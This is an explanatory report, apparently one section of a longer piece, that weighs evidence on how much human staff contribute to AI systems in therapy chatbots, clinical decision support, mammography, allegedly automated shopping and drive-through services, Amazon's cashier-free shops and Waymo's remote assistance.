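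## Health care trials of staff and software working together

Health care researchers have often compared people who get a program with human support to people who get the same program without it, a comparison missing from the Eedi trials. Most of these trials tested online therapy courses that predate generative AI. Newer trials have tested a therapy chatbot that researchers monitored, an AI assistant for clinicians in Nairobi, and software that helps Swedish radiologists read mammograms.

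### Online therapy with and without a guide

Cognitive behavioural therapy teaches people to change the thoughts and habits that keep them depressed. Online versions usually consist of about eight written or recorded sessions. In guided courses, a therapist, student or trained layperson also helps patients with the content, while patients in unguided courses get at most technical help and automated messages.

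The most thorough comparison is by Karyotaki, Efthimiou and colleagues (2021), in *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression*. They obtained individual patients' records from 39 of the 42 eligible randomised trials, and could analyse 8,107 people from 36 of them. They measured depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, on which higher scores mean worse symptoms. By the end of treatment, both kinds of course had lowered scores:

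| | Compared with usual care (95% confidence interval) | Compared with a waiting list (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided course | −0.9 points (−1.5 to −0.3) | −2.5 points (−3.2 to −1.8) |
| Guided course | −1.7 points (−2.3 to −1.1) | −3.3 points (−3.9 to −2.6) |

The course and guide together therefore had an effect of 1.7 points relative to usual care, and about half of that effect remained without the guide. The guide added 0.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 1.4), or roughly 0.15 SD. The courses also looked two to three times as effective when compared with a waiting list as when compared with usual care, which matters for the chatbot trial below.

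Only five of the trials compared guided and unguided courses directly. Their average difference was 0.6 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. The 0.8 figure also draws on indirect evidence from trials that tested one kind of course against usual care or a waiting list. That evidence is weaker because patients in the guided trials may have differed from those in the unguided trials. Direct evidence is stronger for eating disorders. *Self-Guided Psychological Interventions for the Treatment and Prevention of Eating Disorders* pools ten trials that compared guided with unguided self-help, and finds an advantage of 0.26 SD for guidance.

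How much a guide helped patients with depression depended heavily on how ill they were. Patients with mild symptoms did about as well without one. Among those with moderate symptoms, 46% of guided and 39% of unguided patients saw their symptoms fall by at least half. For moderately severe symptoms, the figures were 55% and 40%. A clinic that dismissed its guides because they add only 0.8 points on average would do most harm to its sickest patients. It could reserve the guides for them, as Karyotaki and colleagues suggest. The advantage may also be temporary, since the eight trials that followed patients for longer found no difference between guided and unguided courses after six or twelve months.

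Guides seem to have helped partly by encouraging patients to continue with the program. Patients with a guide completed 76% of the sessions, while those without one completed 54%. Fewer guided patients dropped out of the studies, but the gap was much smaller (25% against 29%). Software can also provide some of this encouragement. *Efficacy of an Internet-based self-help intervention with human guidance or automated messages*, which reports a trial of a loneliness program, cites a pooled estimate that human guidance is only 0.11 SD more effective than automated messages.

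Patients using "unguided" programs sometimes had contact with staff. Many trials began with a diagnostic interview, which might itself motivate people. *Human contact in internet-based interventions for depression* (Krieger, Bur and colleagues, 2023) pooled 56 trials and found an effect of 0.22 SD for programs with no human contact and 0.57 SD for those with contact both before and during treatment. But trials that interview people may also differ in many other ways, such as how carefully they select patients.

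Krieger and colleagues also describe a factorial trial that varied the interview and the guidance separately. Guidance helped, but the interview had no effect of its own, and patients who had an interview but no guidance did worst. Because the trial assigned interviews at random, it is better evidence about them than the pooled comparison. It also shows that two kinds of staff contact can interact. A clinic that kept the interview and cut the guidance might do worse than one that cut both.

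### Therabot and the people reading its messages

Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, writes its own replies instead of leading patients through fixed sessions. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, *NEJM AI*, March 2025) describes the first clinical trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot. The researchers recruited 210 American adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, most of whom were receiving no other treatment. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. For the first four weeks, users got regular prompts to talk. For the next four, they could still start conversations but got no prompts.

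Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that after eight weeks, symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% among those at risk of an eating disorder. These figures compare users with their own earlier scores, so they include any recovery that would have happened anyway. In Karyotaki and colleagues' data, the average score of patients in usual care fell 36%, from 15.2 to 9.8, without any online course. Therabot users improved significantly more than people on the waiting list. That difference is the effect of offering the service, and it is smaller than the 51% if people on the waiting list improved at all.

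Nicholas Jacobson, the Therabot trial's senior author, called the results comparable to the best outpatient therapy. But nobody in the trial was assigned to a therapist, and waiting lists are an easy standard to beat. In *Efficacy of a brief online intervention in reducing excessive worry*, for example, both a guided and an unguided online program had large effects on anxiety compared with a waiting list. To find out what a conversational AI adds, researchers would need to compare Therabot with a scripted course that sends the same number of prompts.

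Jacobson personally monitored all the messages in the Therabot trial, according to MedPath's *First Clinical Trial Shows AI Therapy Bot Effective for Depression and Anxiety*. Heinz and colleagues report that staff stepped in 15 times over a safety concern and 13 times to correct an inappropriate response from the chatbot. To make these corrections, staff contacted the participant directly, according to Awesome Capital's *Mental Health AI Chatbot Rivals Human-Based Therapy in Less Time* (2025), a blog's copy of a news report. Therabot's supervisors acted after it had replied, whereas the Eedi tutors approved each message before a pupil saw it.

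Staff therefore intervened 28 times for 106 users, or about once for every four people. Even if every intervention involved a different person, staff contact could explain the whole effect only if those people gained nearly four times the average benefit. That seems unlikely, so the chatbot probably produced most of the average improvement. The monitoring could still have helped in less visible ways. For instance, users might have taken the conversations more seriously because they knew a clinician might read them.

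It is much harder to say how safe Therabot would be without supervision. The 13 corrected responses might have done no harm, or one of them might have led to a suicide attempt if nobody had noticed it. There is no way to tell from the trial because staff acted each time, and 106 users are too few to measure rare harms. Michael Heinz, the first author, concluded that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously" in mental health. The team was still warning about use without clinicians in July 2026, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). Jacobson told reporters that the trial does not validate commercial therapy apps, most of which probably don't employ trained researchers to watch the conversations.

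*Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper, makes a stronger claim in its title. The study followed 305 adults who used a different chatbot between May and September 2025. It had no comparison group, so it can show whether users felt better but not whether the chatbot caused it.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

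Penda Health runs a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical education and a year of supervised practice. Penda's AI Consult tool, which ran on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, checks the clinicians' notes during a visit. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for advice the clinician can choose to read, and a red pop-up for a serious concern. Clinicians have to acknowledge a red alert, but they don't have to change anything.

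In January 2025 Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to clinicians in both groups. For the clinicians without the tool, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. Comparing the groups revealed a problem in the first weeks, when clinicians who could see the alerts left at least one red warning unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same share as those who couldn't.

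Penda responded with an intensive campaign of implementation support. It appointed a respected clinician at each clinic to coach the others, and showed staff real cases in which an alert had improved care. Managers told clinicians how their rate of unresolved alerts ranked against their colleagues' and publicly praised those who did well. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Doctors who didn't know which clinicians had the AI then rated a random sample of 5,666 visits from the whole period, and found a larger benefit after the campaign began:

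| Type of error | Reduction with AI in the first month | Reduction with AI during the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

Korom and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that active support matters. They are probably right, since advice that clinicians ignore can't help patients. But nobody assigned the coaching at random, and the software improved at the same time. During the first month, Penda found that the tool had become too slow to be useful, rebuilt it to answer in under three seconds on average, and rewrote its instructions to avoid needless alerts. Clinicians had also had a month to get used to the tool. The change in the reduction in treatment errors, from 4% to 13%, could also be due to chance, because the published confidence intervals imply a p-value of about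 0.07 for the difference.

The coaching may also have improved the notes more than the care. Penda urged clinicians to write their notes during the visit so that the AI could comment in time, and the doctors judged each visit from those notes. Better notes are valuable in themselves, but a clinician who examined a patient properly and forgot to record it would look worse than one who did the same and was reminded. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the AI said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference was not statistically significant, and fewer than 40% of patients answered.

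The contributions of AI and staff can also change during a trial. Among Penda clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, while it hardly changed among those without it. The clinicians with the tool had apparently learned to avoid mistakes before the AI pointed them out. If Penda switched the tool off, it might keep some of the benefit for a while. The trial measured the added effect of giving clinicians the AI, which may be larger than the loss from taking it away.

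OpenAI, the vendor, paid for the study, selected the doctors who rated the visits and took part in the analysis. Hiding from the doctors which clinicians had the tool reduces the risk of biased ratings, but not the risk of bias from the choice of clinics. OpenAI says that Penda has a "uniquely strong focus on quality of care". A clinic network without Penda's trainers and data staff might see results closer to those of the first month.

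### A second trial that counted treatment failures

A trial designed to measure patients' health followed almost immediately. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 Penda clinicians at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group.

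After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The result is therefore compatible with a useful reduction in failures or with none. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the comparison group, while another had 90 in the AI group and 585 in the comparison group.

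Clinicians with the AI again wrote better notes, and experts were more likely to judge their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. More specific measures, such as prescribing the right antibiotics or treating high blood pressure, did not clearly improve. The AI helped most with outcomes close to what it had been checking, which resembles the gap in education between results on tests that researchers write and results on independent tests.

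Clinicians still decided how much of the AI's advice to follow. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed it fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%, and the experts thought the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were justified in 28%. More coaching might have increased the benefit. But the experts considered 4% of the advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, so requiring clinicians to follow every alert would remove a protection against the AI's mistakes.

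The trial was too small to show whether patients benefit, because few treatments failed in either group. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that detecting a modest improvement in a setting like this would take more than 100,000 patients. A company with a similar tool will therefore probably have evidence about clinicians' decisions long before it has any about patients' health.

### Mammography in Sweden

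The largest of these trials, with about 106,000 women, compared two ways of screening for breast cancer in Sweden. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is the usual practice. In the other, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read most of the mammograms and two read those with the highest scores. In interim results, the AI-supported method cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

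Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists using the AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with the AI. This difference was not statistically significant, but the result met the trial's main aim, which was to show that screening with the AI was no worse on this measure.

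The share of cancers found at screening rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI. These percentages imply that for every 100 cancers that appeared between screenings in the ordinary group, radiologists had found about 282 at screening. In a group of the same size screened with AI, the corresponding numbers are 88 and 363. Screening with AI therefore caught about 81 more cancers, but only 12 fewer appeared before the next round. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm.

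The trial had no group in which the AI read mammograms by itself, and none in which two radiologists read every mammogram with its help. It therefore measured only the package effect, which is enough for a screening service deciding whether to adopt the same arrangement. Radiologists there would still read every mammogram, with their workload reduced as it was in the trial. A claim about the AI alone would need more evidence, as would a plan to let the AI clear mammograms it rates as low-risk without a radiologist seeing them. That plan would affect most of the women screened, and the trial can't show how many cancers the single radiologist caught among them after the AI had rated their risk as low.

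## Court filings and investigations of hidden human work

The health care researchers openly described their staff's work, but companies that sell automated products have not always done so. Investors and customers have sometimes learned about the staff from prosecutors, regulators or reporters. Some of these accounts are much stronger evidence than others.

### The charges against Nate's founder

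Nate was a shopping app that was supposed to use AI to complete a purchase on any website after a single tap, including choosing the size, filling in the billing and delivery details, and confirming the order. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged the company's founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, alleges that he told investors the app was fully automated except for "edge cases", and that he raised more than $40 million partly on such claims. According to the prosecutors, the real automation rate was "effectively zero percent", and hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases by hand.

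The Information, a technology news site, had already reported in 2022 that Nate used human labour instead of AI, according to Fortune (2025). That report put the share of transactions handled manually at 60% to 100%, which would allow for more automation than the prosecutors do. The two accounts may cover different months or define automation differently. Prosecutors say that in autumn 2021 Saniger had engineers build bots to complete some purchases, after telling investors that Nate used none. A purchase made by a bot needed no contractor but also didn't use the AI that Nate had advertised, so it could count as automated in one account and not in the other.

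The National (2025) reports that, according to the indictment, a natural disaster in the Philippines caused a backlog of purchases, and Nate set up another call centre in Romania. If the app had needed people only for edge cases, losing some of them should have delayed only a few purchases.

These claims are still allegations. Saniger pleaded not guilty and was released on a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). No court had decided whether the charges were true when the article was published on 17 December 2025. A trial could produce better evidence than either side's description, because prosecutors say that Nate had a dashboard showing its automation rate. They allege that Saniger restricted access to it and told employees that the data were a trade secret.

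### Presto's drive-through orders

There is firmer evidence about Presto Automation, which sold restaurants a system called Presto Voice for taking drive-through orders. A January 2025 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), found that the company had misled investors. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no judge or jury tested them. But the SEC quotes messages that Presto's executives wrote at the time, and Presto itself had published the most damaging figures in late 2023, after it learned of the investigation.

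From September 2022, Presto supplied some restaurants with a version based on its own technology. The software turned the customer's speech into text, and workers in countries such as the Philippines and India read the text and entered every order. The software then read a confirmation to the customer. A more advanced version, which Presto began to pilot in June 2023, could complete some orders by itself, but workers still entered about 70% of all orders. Between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto claimed in five filings that its product eliminated human order taking.

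Presto also told investors in January 2023 that its "non-intervention" rate was consistently above 95%. It was counting only interventions by the restaurant's own staff. By the end of that year, Presto's own technology had at least four different rates, depending on who counted as intervening and which restaurants the company included:

| Whose interventions count | Which restaurants | Orders without intervention |
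|---|---|---|
| Restaurant staff only | The best-performing ones | 95% or more |
| Restaurant staff only | All of them | 85% on average |
| Anyone, including off-site workers | Those piloting the advanced version | About 30% |
| Anyone, including off-site workers | Those with the first version (most of them) | 0% |

The first two rates are useful to a restaurant owner for knowing how often an employee will have to stop and take an order, but they are misleading when the company presents them to investors as a measure of automation. In January 2023 one executive objected that Presto was advertising 95% accuracy "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work". That was a slight exaggeration, since the software did transcribe the orders.

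The SEC's order gives less detail about Presto's largest customer, whose restaurants used technology from another company, Hi Auto. Presto reported that 95% to 99% of orders at those restaurants were automated, but it had taken the figures from Hi Auto without checking them. Presto's executives knew that human agents supported Hi Auto's system to some extent, but the SEC does not state how often those agents stepped in.

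An intervention rate also depends on how readily staff intervene. Presto's chief executive argued in 2024 that its off-site workers stepped in too often, according to Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*. Suppose workers take over 70 of every 100 orders, but the software would have got 35 of those right and gets the other 30 right on its own. Without the workers, it would have completed 65 orders correctly.

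The chief executive had an obvious interest in this theory, but Presto could test it by removing the off-site workers. The trade publication Restaurant Dive describes a later version without them, which passes an order to a restaurant employee only when the software detects that it can't finish. Under Presto's original definition, this change could lower the non-intervention rate even if the AI had improved, because restaurant staff would now see the problems that off-site workers used to fix.

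### Reviewers at Amazon's Just Walk Out shops

Amazon's Just Walk Out shops use cameras and sensors to track what customers take, then charge them after they leave. In May 2023 The Information reported on the system's difficulties in *How Amazon's Big Bet on 'Just Walk Out' Stumbled*. According to a later summary, *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, the report put human reviews in mid-2022 at about 700 per 1,000 sales, far above Amazon's target of 20 to 50. Tabla, a Singapore newspaper, reports that the figure came from one unnamed source and that Amazon disputed it.

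Few people noticed the story until April 2024, when Amazon announced that it was removing the system from its American grocery shops. As the story spread, the figure was reported differently. Business Standard wrote that workers had verified 700 of every 1,000 transactions. But workers could make 700 reviews per 1,000 sales while checking fewer than 700 sales, because one sale may need several reviews. If each reviewed sale needed two reviews on average, workers would have checked only 350 of every 1,000 sales.

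Theo Wayt originally reported that more than 1,000 people in India worked on Amazon's Just Walk Out system. Their jobs included labelling video to train it and double-checking some transactions. Some versions of the story said that workers in India watched shoppers live. Wayt complained in *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature* that online media had distorted his report.

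Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, made a similar distinction in an interview, *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech* (Del Rey, 2024). He said that staff reviewed a small portion of purchases before the receipt went out, mainly when the software had low confidence about who had taken what. They also labelled a large share of the early transactions in the big grocery shops, but did this afterwards, to train the software. Kumar thought that the figure of 700 "sounds high" and probably combined different kinds of work.

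The kinds of work differ in what would happen without the staff:

| What staff do | Example | If the staff stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Perform the task | Entering orders for Presto's first version | No orders would go through |
| Check the result | Reviewing a doubtful purchase before Amazon sends the receipt | Some customers would get a late or wrong receipt |
| Label data afterwards | Marking in a video who took which item | Today's receipts would be the same, but the software might improve more slowly |

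Amazon's accounts are not entirely consistent. On its website, Amazon (2024) says its reviewers' job is labelling and that they "don't watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts". That statement could be true even if, as Kumar described, they checked recorded video before a receipt went out. An Amazon spokesperson quoted by Business Standard also acknowledged such checks for "a small minority" of visits. But Jon Jenkins, another executive, said claims of heavy human involvement had "no factual basis", according to Forrester's *No, Amazon Isn't Killing Just Walk Out* (2024). This is hard to reconcile with the large labelling effort Kumar described, though Jenkins mentioned some manual work when new kinds of shop open.

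Neither side's evidence is strong. Outsiders can't question the unnamed source, and Amazon has an interest in the number being low but has declined to publish a figure. Amazon's statements show that people checked some purchases before customers got their receipts, but it is unknown whether they checked 2% of sales or a much larger share.

### Rates per step and rates per order

The confusion over reviews and sales illustrates a more general problem. Suppose a shopping app completes each order in ten steps, such as choosing the size and entering the address, and the software handles 95% of steps without help. If problems arise independently at each step, the chance that an order needs no help is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. The company can truthfully advertise 95% automation even though staff work on about four orders in ten.

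Problems may not be independent, however. 1,000 orders contain 10,000 steps, and staff handle 500 of them. If each of those steps belongs to a different order, staff work on 500 orders and leave 50% untouched. If the problems all occur in the same few orders, perhaps because the software fails at every step on one website, staff work on 50 orders and leave 95% untouched. Software that completes 95% of steps without staff may therefore complete anywhere from 50% to 95% of orders without them, and finding the actual figure requires records of whole orders.

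The same arithmetic may help to explain why Just Walk Out has done better in small shops. For example, if the software flags a hypothetical 2% of items for review, each independently, about 6% of customers who take three items will need a review, compared with about 45% of those who take 30. A grocery shop would therefore need far more staff per sale than a small shop, even with equally good software. Amazon gives other reasons for the change. Kumar said that people on a big shopping trip want to see a running total, which a cart with a screen can show them. Experts cited in Axios' *Amazon's no-checkout flop shows AI's limits* (2024) thought that the system had not improved fast enough to be worth its cost.

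Companies can also choose other units. Those that run driverless cars, for instance, can count help from remote staff per mile or per trip.

### The 700 engineers at Builder.ai

Suspicions of hidden labour can also be wrong. When Builder.ai, a company that made apps for businesses, collapsed in 2025, news outlets reported that its AI had been 700 engineers in India. The Pragmatic Engineer interviewed former Builder.ai engineers for *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"*. They described a real code generator, part of a family of AI products called Natasha, that about 15 engineers had built on top of GPT and Claude models. The generator took a few minutes to write and test its code.

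The story was also implausible. People typing code by hand would have taken perhaps 10 to 30 minutes to answer each request, which is too slow to pass for software. By 2024, using a language model would have been far cheaper than hiring people to pose as an AI programmer, and the product would then have been real AI.

Builder.ai used outsourcing companies to employ between 500 and 1,000 developers in India and several other countries, and they worked on more than 500 apps for clients. The company sold this as a service, and as early as 2021 its advertising said Natasha would build apps with a "network of geeks". The *Financial Times* traced the claim about fake AI to a post on X by a cryptocurrency enthusiast with no history of reporting. The Pragmatic Engineer had repeated the claim a week before publishing the correction.

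The former engineers had a personal stake, since they feared that the story would damage their careers. But they described the system in detail, and Builder.ai had shown it generating code in videos from April 2024, which is much better evidence than an unsupported post. The company collapsed after allegations that it had misled investors about revenue, including an estimate for 2024 that fell from $220 million to about $55 million. That doesn't make the post more credible, because a company can exaggerate its sales and still have working software.

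The investigation does not establish how much the AI contributed to clients' apps, because human developers worked on them with the help of Natasha and other internal tools.

### Capability and benefit

Court filings and investigation records are most informative about what a product could not do at a particular time. The SEC found that the first version of Presto's technology could not process an order without human help, so the AI alone would have completed no orders. Such records are less informative when staff only check the software's work, because the staff may replace good results and miss bad ones. The records also become outdated quickly. Presto's software could finish some orders by itself nine months after the first version appeared, and voice systems built on today's models may finish far more.

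These four cases attracted attention because something had gone wrong, or seemed to have, so they can't show how common hidden labour is. A company whose staff quietly do most of the work may never face an investigation if its investors are content.

The records also contain little about whether customers were better off, because nobody compared the product with ordinary practice. The SEC's order, for example, has no data on whether drivers got their food faster or got what they ordered more often. Amazon does offer some evidence of benefit, reporting that transactions rose by 85% and sales by 112% per game when Lumen Field, a stadium in Seattle, opened its first Just Walk Out shop. These are a vendor's figures with no random assignment, and the new shop may also have had a better layout or more stock. Even if the whole increase came from letting fans skip the queue, they would have saved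 the same time whether software or a person in India settled the doubtful receipts.

Nate's customers likewise had little reason to care who typed in their address, as long as the shoes arrived on time and they didn't mind a stranger handling their details. But it mattered to Nate's investors, who had heard that the business could grow easily because it needed no people. If the prosecutors are right, each additional purchase took a contractor's time.

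## Safety records of systems with people standing by

Companies that run driverless taxis or AI tutors often point out how rarely anything goes wrong. Such a record reflects the whole system, including the staff who correct mistakes before they do harm. Even an accurate record can be a poor guide to how safe the service would be with fewer staff, or with the same staff looking after more customers.

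### Mistakes that get past both the AI and the staff

Suppose that, in the invented maths service, one in 200 of the model's draft hints is unsafe and tutors catch 90% of those. One draft in 2,000 then reaches a pupil as an unsafe message. If the company gives each tutor more pupils and the catch rate drops to 60%, one in 500 gets through. Pupils now see four times as many unsafe messages, although the model hasn't changed.

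| Unsafe drafts | Share that tutors catch | Safe drafts that tutors make unsafe | Unsafe messages that reach pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 90% | None | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 200 | 60% | None | 1 in 500 |
| 1 in 800 | 60% | None | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 200 | 90% | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 670 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 90% | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 950 |

A better model doesn't guarantee a better safety record. In the third row, the model produces a quarter as many unsafe drafts as before, but the tutors check them less well, so pupils are no safer than they were at the start.

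The last two rows allow for tutors who sometimes turn a safe draft into an unsafe message. With the original model, the tutors still prevent far more harm than they cause. With a model that produces only one unsafe draft in 2,000, the tutors roughly double the number of unsafe messages. An outsider who sees only the last column can't tell whether the company's tutors are, on balance, preventing harm or adding to it.

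### Why people miss rare mistakes

The share of errors that staff catch varies. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it made an unusually large jump. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour.

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in *Nature* that volunteers who searched cluttered pictures for tools missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If reviewers of AI output behave the same way, they will catch a smaller share of its mistakes as the AI improves. Professional reviewers have more training and more at stake than those volunteers, so the drop may be smaller for them.

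Another difficulty is overreliance, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without checking it properly. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell less, from 82% to about 45%.

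People can also trust a computer too little. At Penda's clinics in Nairobi, clinicians who could see red alerts at first left about as many unresolved as colleagues who couldn't see them. A company therefore can't assume that reviewers in a larger service will catch as large a share of errors as a few experts did in a pilot.

### How Waymo's remote staff help its cars

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has remote assistance agents who respond to requests for advice from its cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states the company's position that these agents advise and do not drive. The agents don't watch the cars continuously, and the software can reject their advice.

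In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), which makes driverless lorries, replied that its lorries should stay safe even if nobody answers a request, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo replied that its remote staff do tasks ranging from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. They take seconds on average to answer, and the car keeps making its own driving decisions while it waits. Most requests resolve themselves before anyone answers. Waymo does not design the requests to help a car avoid an imminent collision.

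One tool that comes closer to remote driving lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour. Waymo wrote in February that nobody had yet used it outside training.

At that time, about 70 agents were on duty at any moment for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drove over four million miles a week. That is 11,760 agent-hours a week (70 × 168), or roughly 340 miles driven per agent-hour.

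This figure is not an intervention rate, because it doesn't show how the agents spent the hour. If each answer took 30 seconds, an agent who was busy all the time would give 120 answers an hour, or one about every three miles. An agent who was busy a tenth of the time would give one every 28 miles. Some of the agents' time also goes on other work, since the 70 include a team that handles collisions and talks to the police.

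### The rate that seven companies withheld

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, covers seven companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox). None of them disclosed how often its staff intervene. Only Waymo had agents overseas. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one.

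Waymo withheld the raw number of requests. It argued that the number is not material to the software's performance, since the software resolves most requests by itself, and that the data are a trade secret. May Mobility objected that companies don't measure sessions in a standard way, so comparisons could mislead.

These are reasonable objections to publishing a single number. Presto's drive-through system, for example, had four different non-intervention rates. But Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the car's driving plan, which leaves out the requests that resolve themselves, and Waymo didn't answer that either. Waymo wrote that requests per mile have fallen materially, which would be useful evidence if it came with figures.

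One of the Markey report's weaker arguments is that transmission delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds are a serious risk. It cites research that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but Waymo's agents don't drive. They take seconds to answer, so another tenth of a second makes little difference. It matters more whether the answer is right and whether the scene has changed by the time it arrives.

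The report also argues that cars must depend on staff if they pull over when they lose contact with them. These cars do need staff to finish some journeys, but they need staff for safety only if they can't find a safe place to stop or if stopping there creates a new danger.

When the report came out, Senator Edward J. Markey called on the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, to investigate and said he was working on legislation to restrict the use of remote operators, according to a press release from his office.

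### A wrong answer about a school bus

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US accident investigator, gives a preliminary account of a school bus incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. Several other drivers went past the bus. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an agent in Michigan replied "No". The car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and no crash occurred.

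Markey's office asked whether the agent had an American driving licence. A missing licence is an unlikely explanation, because the office itself found that the Waymo agents without one are overseas, and this agent was in Michigan.

The car had correctly stopped, but the agent's advice led it to break the law, much as a tutor can turn a safe draft into an unsafe message. All seven companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. That protection works best when the car can detect the danger, such as a cyclist in the path an agent has suggested. It is much weaker when the car requests help with something its software is uncertain about.

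Waymo's cars might not treat school buses any better without staff. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo had recalled its cars in December, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. It is unclear how many of those followed an agent's advice.

Prompt help from remote staff can also limit the harm after a crash, but it does not change the crash count. When a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, an agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The student reported minor injuries.

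### What Waymo's crash figures support

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. On its safety data page, Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The published differences imply these approximate totals:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
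|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |

Chance alone can't explain the gap, even though three serious crashes is a small number. If the true average for that distance were nine, the probability of seeing three or fewer would be only about 2%, and nine would still be 84% below the human figure.

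Waymo produced the comparison itself, but the crash counts come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and anyone can download the data. The figure for human drivers' injury crashes includes a correction for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the comparison would still show about 74% fewer injury crashes for Waymo's cars.

The comparison therefore supports the claim that Waymo's service, with the staff it had, was involved in far fewer injury crashes per mile than average human drivers on similar streets. The missing intervention rate doesn't weaken that claim, because if a staff member's advice prevented some crashes, the people who would have been hurt still benefited.

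If Waymo describes its agents' work accurately, the software must deserve most of the credit for avoiding sudden collisions, because an agent who isn't watching and takes seconds to answer can't brake for a child who runs into the road. Agents might still prevent some crashes indirectly, for instance by getting a stuck car moving before another driver hits it. Front-to-rear collisions accounted for 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, and Waymo's advantage over human drivers was smaller for these (48%) than for injury crashes in general. Such collisions might become more common if agents took longer to answer.

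The figures also don't show that Waymo could keep its record with half as many agents per car. The data can't separate what the automated driving system did from what the agents did, but in a September statement Waymo calls the data "unequivocal" and credits the system, which it calls the "Waymo Driver", with preventing at least 841 injuries.

The comparison also does not show that Waymo's cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver, because the human figures include drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo says that nobody has good data on how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

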